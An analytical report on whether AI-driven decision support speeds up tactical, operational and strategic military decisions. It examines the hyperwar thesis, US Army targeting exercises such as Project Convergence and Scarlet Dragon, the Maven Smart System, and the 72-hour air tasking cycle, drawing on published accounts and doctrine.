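# Does AI speed up every level of war? Tactical, operational and strategic decisions compared

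## The three levels of war and the pace of decisions at each

Military theory commonly divides war into three levels. The tactical level covers individual battles and engagements, where units find and attack particular targets. At the operational level, commanders decide when and where to fight many engagements so that a campaign reaches a military objective. At the strategic level, governments and top commanders set war aims, allocate forces and decide whether to start, widen or end a war.

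Over the past decade, armed forces have brought artificial intelligence (AI) into this structure, largely through decision-support systems, which gather data, suggest options and pass on orders while a human formally decides. The clearest result so far is decision compression, meaning less time between receiving information and acting on it. According to Vision of Humanity, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said of the 2026 war with Iran that AI had cut work that took hours and sometimes days to seconds. Most such evidence concerns finding and striking targets. Whether AI also speeds up campaign planning and political decisions is disputed.

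### One strike, three decisions

In a hypothetical rocket strike on a road bridge, the launcher's crew receives the coordinates, confirms that no friendly troops are near, and fires. Those decisions take seconds or minutes, while a battalion commander planning an attack around the same bridge may need a few hours. A headquarters far behind the crew chose the bridge because enemy reserves must cross it to reach the front. Its staff weighed the bridge against a rail junction and two fuel depots, and set the strike for the fourth day of the offensive, when the reserves would be on the road. Such a plan takes days or weeks to make, and the staff then adjusts it daily. Months earlier, a government had allowed the campaign, ruled out any strike across a neighbour's border, and persuaded an ally to lend its airfields. Governments usually take weeks or months over such decisions, though a warning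 of incoming missiles can leave a head of government only minutes.

These durations are order-of-magnitude estimates, and no doctrine fixes them. They also differ from planning horizons, which measure how far ahead a decision reaches. Guardian Framework's *The Time Perspective* gives a rule of thumb that tactical planning covers about the next 48 hours, or a few weeks at most. Matheny (2016), in *The Fourth Level of War*, compares the levels to wheels of increasing size, with the smallest turning fastest, and adds that strategic results may take years to appear.

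How much a faster decision helps depends on what commanders at the level above are waiting for. If their plan is to destroy a bridge on day four, a crew that can fire in one minute instead of ten won't bring it down any sooner. But those nine minutes can determine whether the crew hits a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. US forces usually count six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against whom and on whose authority a unit may use force. Pre-delegation means giving a lower commander authority to use force, or building that authority into a machine, before the situation arises. One such machine is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* describes how, in its autonomous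 mode, the Phalanx picks targets by radar, rates the threat and fires. Once someone has approved that mode, nobody has to approve each shot, though a human can still abort.

### Where the middle level came from

For most of history, writers on war used only two categories, tactics and strategy. By the end of the 19th century, armies had grown so large that one battle could no longer settle a war, and theorists began to study how to link battles as a separate subject. Owen (2012), in *The Operational Level Of War Does Not Exist*, traces the idea to the Soviet officer A. A. Svechin, who in 1927 defined an operation as an effort by troops towards an intermediate goal in one theatre of war. Soviet writers called the skill of linking battles "operational art".

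English-speaking armies took up operational art in 1982, when the US Army published a new edition of its field manual FM 100-5. Kelly and Brennan (2009), in *Alien*, argue that the Americans changed the idea. In the Soviet version, strategy laid down the campaign and operational art carried out parts of it. The Americans made operational art a level of war, with a commander who designed the campaign, and so reduced political leaders to "strategic sponsors" who set goals and waited for victory. Kelly and Brennan want national capitals to design campaigns again and politicians to be involved in "the minute-to-minute conduct of war". Owen would drop the middle level. He argues that putting battles in a useful order is good tactics and using them to win the war is strategy, which leaves nothing for a middle level to connect. *Pick a Level. Any Level*, a post on the blog Doctrine and Disorder,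 makes a milder complaint. It accepts that the levels describe nested operations well enough, but objects that a war has one outcome and that talk of winning tactically while losing strategically lets officers disown the loss.

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) splits the strategic level into national and theatre strategy, making four levels in all. It describes them as "conceptual, without finite limits or boundaries". One commander may act at two of them.

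The dispute over names matters less for a comparison of speeds. Whatever the work is called, someone has to decide whether to strike the bridge or the rail junction, and that takes longer than firing. The dispute does affect who ought to take more time over decisions. If Kelly and Brennan are right, a campaign headquarters that keeps speeding up without involving its politicians is repeating the old mistake of leaving them out.

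### Where the time goes

The usual argument for deciding quickly comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the OODA loop, and noted that pilots who completed it faster than their opponents won. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, recounts how Boyd extended the idea to campaigns and strategy over the next two decades. As he did so, he shifted the emphasis from speed to orientation, the step at which people interpret what they see through their experience, culture and training. The aim became to disrupt the opponent's understanding of events, which speed alone would not do.

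Popular versions of the OODA loop keep the circle but leave out the role of orientation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, distinguishes the "simple" four-step loop from Boyd's full diagram, where orientation shapes the other three steps and their results feed back into it. Johnson also reports the criticism that, outside air combat, the loop offers little help to anyone managing nuclear brinkmanship, a civil war or an insurgency. Turning first lets a pilot take the shot, but a government that settles on a war aim first may only choose the wrong aim sooner.

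The loop also describes one decision at a time, whereas a headquarters has hundreds in progress. Judging whether a headquarters has become faster requires measuring both delay (how long one decision takes from start to finish) and throughput (how many decisions it completes in a given time).

In this invented example, each target needs 50 minutes of analysis and then 10 minutes of a commander's attention. The extra analysts in the second row stagger their work so that no target has to wait.

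| Arrangement | Delay per target | Targets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst, one commander | 60 minutes | 1.2 |
| Five analysts, one commander | 60 minutes | 6 |
| Software analyses a target in 1 minute, one commander | 11 minutes | 6 |
| The same software, and the commander spends 1 minute | 2 minutes | 60 |

Hiring analysts multiplies throughput by five but doesn't change the delay. Software then cuts the delay by more than four fifths but doesn't raise throughput, because the commander has become the pacing step, the slowest part of the process, which sets the speed of the whole. If thirty targets arrive together, the last one waits five hours for approval, however fast the software is. The tenfold jump in the final row comes from the commander spending a tenth as long considering each target. A report that an army "strikes ten times as many targets" could therefore describe any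 of several changes, some of which have little to do with better machines.

Delay has three sources. The first is handling information, which includes collecting, sorting, comparing, writing up and sending it on. The second is moving people and weapons. The third is getting consent from a commander, a lawyer, an ally or a cabinet. Watson explains in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that layers of review and authorization stand between having a weapon and using it, and that commanders must check that a target is lawful, that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and that they have taken feasible precautions.

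Software acts directly only on the first source, information. The total time is *T* = *I* + *M* + *C*, where *I* is the time for information, *M* for movement and *C* for consent. However far software shrinks *I*, the total cannot fall below *M* + *C*. An air strike might need 20 minutes of information work, 30 minutes of flying and 10 minutes for approval. Cutting the information work to one minute would reduce the total from 60 minutes to 41, which crews would notice. A government might spend thirty days deciding whether to widen a war, two of them on staff papers. Software that wrote the papers instantly would save less than 7% of that time.

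These categories overlap a little. A program that finds a launcher closer to the target also shortens movement, and a clearer briefing may win consent sooner. Pre-delegation has a much larger effect because it removes the need for consent at the moment of decision. But the software then gets credit for time saved by a change of policy, and the person who agreed beforehand knew less about the case.

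Getting consent probably takes up a larger share of decision time at higher levels. Matheny says that technology matters more than policy at the tactical level, but that policy becomes more important at each higher level and predominates at the strategic level. If so, AI should speed up the rocket crew's decisions most and the cabinet's least.

An opponent can upset this expectation. Watson imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific in which an AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a strait. Defensive software repositions missile defences and drafts counter-strikes, and within minutes political leaders receive a brief with recommended responses and confidence scores, although nobody is yet sure what the fleet is doing. If those leaders also answer within minutes, they have cut their deliberation short because they fear that waiting would be worse. Strategic decisions can therefore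 become faster even when software has not made deliberation more efficient or good decisions easier to reach.

### The hyperwar thesis

"On Hyperwar," a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, took the argument for speed to its limit. It was written by John Allen, a retired US Marine general who had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) summed up its scenes as wars in which autonomous swarms act in real time, without human decisions, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks.

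In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, Husain and Allen define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, making responses nearly instantaneous. Humans give "broad, high-level inputs", and machines plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions without further instruction.

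The argument starts from human limits. People decide slowly, can attend to few things at once, and tire. The evidence includes a well-known finding, since disputed, that judges rule differently when hungry. Software does not tire, and anyone can copy it cheaply, which would give an army an effectively infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". Machines could also coordinate many sensors and weapons at once. A small force could then repeatedly gather where the enemy is weak, strike, and scatter before help arrived. Finally, robots need energy and ammunition but no food or field hospitals, so the supply train shrinks.

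In a 2021 talk, *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) also warned, according to the summary, that if the United States was slow to adopt these systems, it would decide more slowly than its opponents and suffer more surprises, and that those opponents were already investing. Chinese officers have reasoned similarly. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Army Command College on a coming "singularity", when combat moves too fast for the human brain and people must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre thinks such a change would take decades. It would also affect more than tactics, in Scharre's view, because people might still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to limit it or to stop it when they wished.

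The thesis claims both that responses become almost instant and that decisions become almost unlimited in number. The case for both claims is strongest at the tactical level. Most of the concrete examples in the extract are tactical, such as air-to-air combat, quadcopters flying through forests, and drones covering for lost members of the swarm. The closest example to a campaign decision is working out how an enemy might reinforce a given place, which is largely information handling. Husain and Allen say software can supply strategic decisions but give no example. They also don't explain how consent would speed up. Consent remains only in the broad inputs at the start, which makes hyperwar, in effect, pre-delegation on the largest possible scale. Whether governments would grant that much authority in advance is a political question that faster processors do not settle.

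### Two meanings of "collapse"

The belief that technology is merging the levels of war is older than military AI. Douglas Macgregor, a US Army officer, wrote in 1992 of "the merging levels of war", as sensors and long-range weapons let commanders fight across the whole depth of a theatre at once. In *The strategic corporal*, Krulak (1999), then commandant of the US Marine Corps, gave a name to the idea that a junior Marine's actions could have strategic consequences. Marines might hand out aid, keep the peace and fight within the same few city blocks, and cheap cameras and the internet could spread news of one corporal's mistake around the world. Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited* presents this as an argument for investing in people, so that even the most junior leaders could serve strategic aims under constant scrutiny.

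*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) described movement in the opposite direction. Live video from drones had tempted senior officers to run small fights from far away. One four-star general watched a compound for two hours before ordering a strike, and also chose the size of the bomb. A battalion commander in Iraq had four generals, with twelve stars among them, directing where to place units in a single battle. In another case, information that an Air Force officer believed could have saved lives "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

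Singer's cases are anecdotes, many of them from frustrated subordinates, but they show that faster communication can slow decisions. The network moved pictures faster than any before it. Because generals could now see the target, they wanted to approve it. Waiting for their approval used up the time saved, and some decisions took longer than when a captain had made them alone.

Recent writers give AI the role that Macgregor gave to sensors. Contributors to Small Wars Journal (2026) argue that AI shortens the cycle of sensing, analysis and response in both "tactical engagement(s) and strategically relevant decision-making". Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* describes AI as reshaping every level of warfare, from the electronics in individual weapons to the analysis behind grand strategy. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post makes the narrower claim that machines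 already make decisions at the tactical edge, where there may be only seconds to decide, and that those decisions are neither strategic nor political.

Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "collapse" in two senses. In the first, the levels collapse when decisions at all of them become equally fast, so that a cabinet settles a war aim about as quickly as a crew chooses a target. In the second, they collapse when a tactical act has immediate strategic effects, as when an air-defence crew shoots down an airliner. Krulak's corporal belongs to the second sense, because the government has to deal with the consequences but nothing in the story requires it to decide anything quickly. Singer's general fits neither sense very well, since the same person acts at two levels and slows one of them down.

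Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. Exercises that cut targeting from minutes to seconds don't measure how long a cabinet needs, and a single disastrous strike does not show that campaign planning has sped up. The second kind of collapse may also be less common than its fame suggests. Matheny calls it "usually rare" and says its effects mostly fade, giving the example of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which lifted American morale but did not stop al-Qaeda from fighting. Johnson expects AI to make this kind of collapse more common. As machines prepare more of what commanders see, analysis becomes harder to separate from judgement, and Johnson concludes that keeping AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its strategic effects.

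One of the two claims can also hold without the other, which would be dangerous. Tactical decisions might become much faster and have immediate strategic effects, while governments still deliberate at the old pace. Leaders would then spend a crisis reacting to what their own forces had already done. This matters for the proposal to automate tactics and leave strategy to humans, because that proposal depends on tactical decisions having mostly tactical effects.

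Does AI speed up decisions at every level of war, or mainly the work of finding and striking targets? Where decisions stayed slow, was it because information was lacking, forces had to move, or somebody had to agree? Did the fast decisions affect only the level at which people or machines made them?

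## Faster targeting in the Project Convergence and Scarlet Dragon exercises

The most quoted figures for faster targeting come from two series of US Army exercises that began in 2020. Army Futures Command, which oversees the Army's new weapons programmes, created Project Convergence to connect sensors and weapons that separate teams were developing. Officials said it cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina that commands four divisions, started Scarlet Dragon to test AI in targeting. The Scarlet Dragon figure measures manpower rather than speed, with about 20 people matching a wartime staff of more than 2,000.

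### From satellite to howitzer at Yuma

The first Project Convergence ran for about six weeks in August and September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground, a weapons range in the Arizona desert. It ended with live firing on 21 and 23 September, which more than 100 senior Army leaders came to watch, according to *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020).

C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes each step of one engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, more than 1,300 miles away. There, a machine-learning program called Prometheus combined the images with other sensor data and picked out likely targets, a task called automatic target recognition. Each target then appeared on the Tactical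 Assault Kit, a digital map of friendly and enemy forces.

FIRESTORM, the program that pairs targets with weapons, ran inside that map. It used data on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and other nearby threats to work out which weapon should fire. It also prevented two units from shooting at the same target, a conflict operators would otherwise have had to resolve by telephone. In this run, FIRESTORM recommended a long-range howitzer. Operators approved the choice, and the crew fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

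Image analysis probably accounted for much of the time saved. Willie Nelson, who led Futures Command's work on space, said in Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data ‘From Space To Mud’* that analysts in the United States would have needed many hours to analyze the same imagery. Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some runs operators sent a drone to check what it had found.

The runs were small. Lacdan's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020) describes a format of two sensors, two weapons and two targets. The targets were mock-ups of equipment such as tanks and air defences, according to *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020), Stars and Stripes' report from the range. General John Murray, the head of Futures Command, called the equipment "very immature technologies" in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*.

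### When the clock started and stopped

The accounts of the 20 seconds do not all measure the same interval.

| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army officials, in C4ISRNET | A sensor collects data | Someone orders a weapon to engage | 20 seconds, down from 20 minutes |
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | A satellite or drone detects the target | The artillery opens fire | Under 20 seconds, with "some success" |
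| The goal beforehand, in Lacdan | A sensor sees the target | The weapon hits it | Under 20 seconds |
| One demonstration, in Stars and Stripes | A satellite spots an object | The howitzer fires | Under one minute |

C4ISRNET gives the clearest definition of the time measured, which ends with an order. Officials added that the time depended on network quality and on how many relays the data passed through. The goal in Lacdan's article cannot apply to the 40-kilometre shot, because the shell would have had to average two kilometres per second to arrive within 20 seconds, roughly twice the speed at which a howitzer shell leaves the barrel.

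C4ISRNET also reports that identifying the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight, so the flight had become the slowest step. If the flight lasted 90 seconds, the time from sensor data to impact would have fallen from 21.5 minutes to just under two. That is about a twelvefold improvement, compared with a sixtyfold improvement for the part that officials timed.

All four versions leave out the start of the kill chain, when somebody decides where a satellite should look, and the time needed at the end to check whether the shot destroyed the target. Nelson explained that some commercial imagery companies automated the decision about where to look, but that military and intelligence satellites still needed human intervention. The Army owned no satellites and had to request pictures from other agencies.

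The 20-minute starting point is also vague. Murray spoke of "tens of minutes" in the wars against Iraq, counting until rounds landed on the target. Comparing that with a time measured only to the firing order overstates how much time the software saves, because only the earlier figure includes the shell's flight.

Roque (2020), who watched the 23 September demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, judged in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal. Roque also saw multiple misfires, after which people at the base began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. Lacdan (2020) acknowledged in the Army's own report, *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, that the demonstrators missed some targets. The Army had built the network for the event, and Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said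 the network could not be scaled up as it stood.

Coffman also said that passing data from space to weapons looked simple but had taken weeks of coding. According to Murray, programmers were rewriting software every night. A soldier still had to correct grid references by hand, because the satellite terminal gave eight digits and the artillery's fire-control program expected ten. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or the share completed within twenty seconds, so that figure is best read as the result of a good run that may not have been typical.

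### From prototypes to a division

Stars and Stripes reported in 2020 that it might take a decade for soldiers at one of the Army's main training centres to use anything like FIRESTORM. It took less than six years, although progress in ordinary units was slow at first. Breaking Defense (2025) described the "gates" that target data still had to pass through before a howitzer crew in the 4th Infantry Division could fire. The program that supported this work had entered service in 1995, and the division was testing a replacement. In the 2025 Project Convergence exercise, robotic vehicles led an imagined assault on Fort Irwin, California, although Defense One (2025) noted that the Army did not yet have such robots.

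The latest edition, Project Convergence Capstone 6, ran at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops took part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The 4th Infantry Division and contingents from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand fought a US regiment that played the enemy. The division used a prototype, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines artillery, supply and airspace data that the Army previously kept in separate systems.

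AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026), from a military communications association, reports more than 2,000 fire missions, an average of about eight an hour over ten days. It gives the time to target as "minutes to seconds" but doesn't say which steps that includes. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says that NGC2 shortened the digital kill chain but gives no times. Capstone 6 is therefore much better evidence than Yuma that a large formation can use such software repeatedly, but worse evidence of how long one engagement takes.

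The published results cover fire missions, connections and the tracking of units within one division, and divisions mostly fight battles that a higher headquarters has arranged. The results therefore don't establish that the exercise tested "decision speed at the operational level", as General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said it did. Nobody has published how long a campaign decision took at Fort Irwin, with or without NGC2.

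Reports also differ on how well the network held up. Joseph Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, said connectivity remained strong under persistent attack. A DefenseScoop reporter spent four days at the exercise for *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers told the reporter about semi-frequent connection problems, overheating hardware and applications that lacked some of the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They also found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. DefenseScoop's account deserves more weight on daily use because it draws on soldiers who used the equipment.

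### How the Maven Smart System works

Scarlet Dragon began as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*). In the first field trial, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open. The system sent the target's details to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By August 2024, it took less than one minute, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

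Between those dates the corps developed the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, beginning with intelligence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) uses interviews and a visit to an exercise to reconstruct what followed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and the corps offered a place to try it. The corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by how efficiently soldiers could target, which left the developers free to change the software as they learned.

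At least 21 companies took part, working in 90-day cycles timed to coincide with exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers could therefore report faults while the programmers were still working on the system. For example, when changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, users noticed and helped the developers improve it. Operators also learned to switch algorithms off when their accuracy fell.

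CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how the system handles a target:

1. The software collects data from many sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
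3. An analyst checks the label and selects a target.
4. The software lists aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user chooses a weapon, and the software carries the request to whoever must approve it.
6. After approval, the user sends the order, watches the result through the sensors and records the damage.

Software does most of the searching, ranking and forwarding. People still check that it has labelled each object correctly, choose the weapon and authorize the strike. The Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, said this work once required eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Cukor estimated that before analysts had such software, they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

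Large language models have since let users question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. These multiples are hard to use without knowing whether "speed" meant the delay for each target or the number of targets.

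### Twenty people and more than two thousand

Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS repeated the result in 2026 but took it from Probasco, so the comparison still rests on one source.

This finding is about manpower. If the two cells processed the same number of targets in the same time, each person in the new cell did the work of about 100 people in the old one, but no target came under fire sooner. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, and does not specify the measure of performance.

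Cukor's estimate suggests that automating data gathering would not by itself explain such a saving. If software did all the data gathering and analysts spent as long as before analysing each target, each analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets. To reach 100 times as many, the software would also have to do some of the analysis, or people would have to spend less time on it. This calculation is crude, since Cukor was speaking loosely and the 2003 staff did many jobs.

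The comparison also sets an exercise against a war. The staff in 2003 had to cover a large area and many real targets, with friendly troops advancing and civilians nearby, whereas the corps practised on targets it had set up or simulated. Probasco also saw company engineers teaching soldiers to use the system and noting what frustrated them. A full comparison would count those engineers and the contractors who maintained the algorithms.

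### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, each of which either selects or dismisses a target. The force would have to complete one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour and have 72 seconds for each, or 36 seconds if an analyst and an officer from the group both had to examine every target. A single commander approving all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. If each approval took a minute, the work would require 17 commanders.

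These averages may make the goal look more reckless than it is. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 decisions are easy dismissals, such as a box around a tractor, and take five seconds each. The 20 people would then have more than 11 minutes of one person's time for each of the remaining 100. If most of the boxes contain plausible targets, they would not have that extra time. Unless the Army also states how many targets people dismiss, readers can tell little from the goal about how carefully anyone would consider a strike.

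There is no good evidence that the Army has reached this rate. Probasco presented it as a hope in August 2024, and Army Times called it the "ultimate goal" the same month. The 2026 CSIS account reports no test at that rate, but it says US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war. That is about 42 targets an hour, not counting any that people considered and rejected.

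### Live target data for the defence secretary

In early 2023 Central Command used Scarlet Dragon Oasis, an offshoot of the series, to try to speed up approval as well as detection. Cogbill, then responsible for fires at Central Command, explained the problem in Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War*. Junior commanders can approve some targets themselves. Strategic targets carry the most risk and need approval from the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president, which could take days or weeks. Staff might have to print material in secure rooms, prepare slides with more than 100 top-secret photographs, and then keep track of which version was the latest.

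In the exercise, an analyst could pass live data on a target up to the defence secretary, so that both looked at the same page. This could affect the decision as well as its speed. If civilians approached a communications hub after intelligence officers had first spotted it, an old slide would not show them, but the defence secretary could see them on the live page and hold back.

AI played a modest part in this. Colonel Molly Solsbury, who led an intelligence brigade, said it saved time on chores such as copying text and checking that an email had reached the right people. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, listed obstacles that such automation could not remove. Two offices might have a working connection but no permission to share the data, or their staffs might not understand each other's procedures.

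Some of the time that seems to go on consent is therefore spent handling information, and software can shorten that work. Defense One gives no times from before and after, so the saving in this case is unknown. Faster delivery also doesn't determine how long a defence secretary needs to think. A live picture could even slow approval, as it did when drone video tempted Singer's generals to supervise small fights. Solsbury's point that contradictions come to light sooner is a good reason to share data widely, but somebody then has to resolve them. The approval came from the strategic level, but the decision concerned a single target, so the exercise did not test whether a government could choose its war aims faster.

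### Jamming, concealment and return fire

All these times depend on connections that an enemy can attack. Murray warned in 2020 that jamming and hacking would restrict US forces' bandwidth, and the 20-second figure varied with the network even when nobody was attacking it. Capstone 6 was a harder test, with an opposing regiment that could act freely and, according to British officers, extensive jamming. One drone kept its link despite an attempt to disrupt it.

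Even so, the test did not cover everything an enemy might do to a network. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how computer-generated units sent messages to create realistic traffic, which shows whether a network can carry the load of a large battle. The Army was still working on more complex simulations of failing connections, and the team hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattack, by the next experiment.

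Hidden targets take time to find before targeting can begin. A mock-up in the desert or an inflatable tank in the open is much easier to find than a missile launcher in a shed. Russian and Chinese artillery also practises "shoot and scoot", firing quickly and driving away. Faster targeting helps a great deal once a launcher has fired and revealed its position. A crew that needs five minutes to leave will escape a 20-minute response but may not escape a two-minute one. But if the launcher first stays hidden for two days, software that turns an image into a firing order in 20 seconds does not shorten that wait.

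Scarlet Dragon has not tested how the small targeting cell would perform under return fire. Twenty people are easier to move and conceal than 2,000, and the Army wants NGC2 to make command posts smaller and harder to detect. But if those 20 do the work of the old staff, one accurate missile could halt all of that work.

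## Shortening the 72-hour air tasking cycle

In a large air campaign, a strike planned in the normal way takes about three days to prepare. Most of the work happens in an air operations center, a headquarters whose staff turns a commander's priorities into an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft, weapons, targets, times and refuelling for each 24 hours of air operations. One order can cover hundreds of targets, all chosen to serve a campaign, so this planning belongs to the operational level. That makes it a better guide than the Army's firing exercises to whether AI can speed up decisions above the tactical level.

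*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that AI decision-support systems could greatly shorten the cycle. It traces the cycle's timetable to the Vietnam War and finds the same one in joint doctrine from 2018 and an Air Force manual from 2024. The system it proposes does not exist yet, so the report infers its estimates from other systems.

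### Where the three days go

The hours in this table, which come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, count back from the moment when aircraft begin to carry out the order.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive with the day's objectives and priorities |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan that matches aircraft and weapons to targets |
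| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its supporting instructions |
| Preparation by flying units | 12 to 0 | Armed aircraft and crews with detailed plans |

The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all services in a theatre, first sets objectives. Under *JP 3-30*, the US joint doctrine for air operations, this commander also decides how to divide the air effort among competing purposes, such as supporting ground troops and destroying air defences. The air commander's staff turns those choices into a directive for the day.

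The services then nominate targets. Staff check that each target serves the day's objectives, merge the nominations into one ranked list, and draw a "cut line" below which they don't expect to have enough aircraft. The joint force commander or a delegate approves the list 36 hours before execution.

Weaponeering means choosing the type and number of weapons that will have the desired effect. Putting a building out of use temporarily takes different weapons from destroying its contents. Allocation means finding aircraft that can get those weapons past the air defences, along with qualified crews, escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers. Planners often cannot give every target its best match, so they revise their choices. They can start this stage from a draft target list, so it overlaps with target development by 12 hours. Order production then adds details such as call signs, radio frequencies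 and the tanker that will refuel each aircraft.

Flying units use the last 12 hours to plan and prepare their missions. *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint doctrine for targeting, calls the stage after the order's release "execution planning and force execution", and its timeline shows tactical mission planning as a separate activity. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), ground crews prepare the aircraft while aircrews plan their missions, and the aircrews may have to fly in from distant airfields. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the Air Force, adds that units get their plans more than ten hours ahead so that they can plan in enough detail to reduce the risk.

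Air Force doctrine attributes the length of the whole cycle directly to physical limits, because aircraft take time to arm and fly. Lingel and colleagues at RAND instead attribute it to coordination meetings, which take up much of the planning time, and to reviews by commanders and lawyers at several levels. Physical limits account well for the final 12 hours, but not for the 60 hours a headquarters needs before that, which meetings and reviews explain more convincingly.

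### Five orders in progress

Each air tasking order takes three days to prepare, but a new one comes out every day because different teams work on different orders at the same time. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN13-1AOCV3* (2024), the manual for air operations centers, assigns long-range and near-term guidance to a strategy division, the 48 hours before execution to a combat plans division, and the current day to a combat operations division. At any moment, three orders are in preparation, aircraft are flying a fourth, and staff are assessing the results of a fifth.

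With a 72-hour cycle and a new order every 24 hours, three air tasking orders are in progress at any time. A shorter cycle would reduce that number and let each day's strikes reflect more recent information and priorities. It would not by itself increase the number of strikes, which also depends on the supply of aircraft, crews and bombs.

The approval of the target list, 36 hours before execution, is the deadline that commanders notice most. A target that misses it by a minute goes on the next day's list, and no aircraft will attack it under the normal procedure for at least 60 hours. The order covers a full day, so a target scheduled near the end of that day could wait 84 hours.

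General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, met this problem repeatedly. A witness who co-wrote the CSET paper recalls Franks's frustration at having to wait three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets. The staff already knew about these targets, but they had suddenly become more important, and Franks wanted them to replace less important ones in the order for the next day or the day after. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the 72-hour cycle. Each substitution takes an aircraft away from another mission, which may leave an escort with nothing to protect or a tanker in the wrong place. In all but the simplest cases, planners cannot work out these effects by hand in the time available.

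### Dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting handles targets that planners know about early enough to include in an order. Dynamic targeting handles those that appear too late and late changes to planned targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against assuming that deliberate targets are fixed and dynamic ones mobile. Planners can put most mobile targets in an order, and a building becomes a dynamic target if its importance becomes clear too late.

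Dynamic targeting follows the same six kill chain steps as any other strike, but much faster. In its 2016 doctrine, the U.S. Air Force calls it a "misperception" that requests must arrive 72 to 96 hours ahead, because aircraft can strike within minutes of receiving information. To do this, the air operations center redirects aircraft already flying or waiting on alert. Staff must check that an aircraft's bombs and fuses suit the new target, since nobody can change them in the air.

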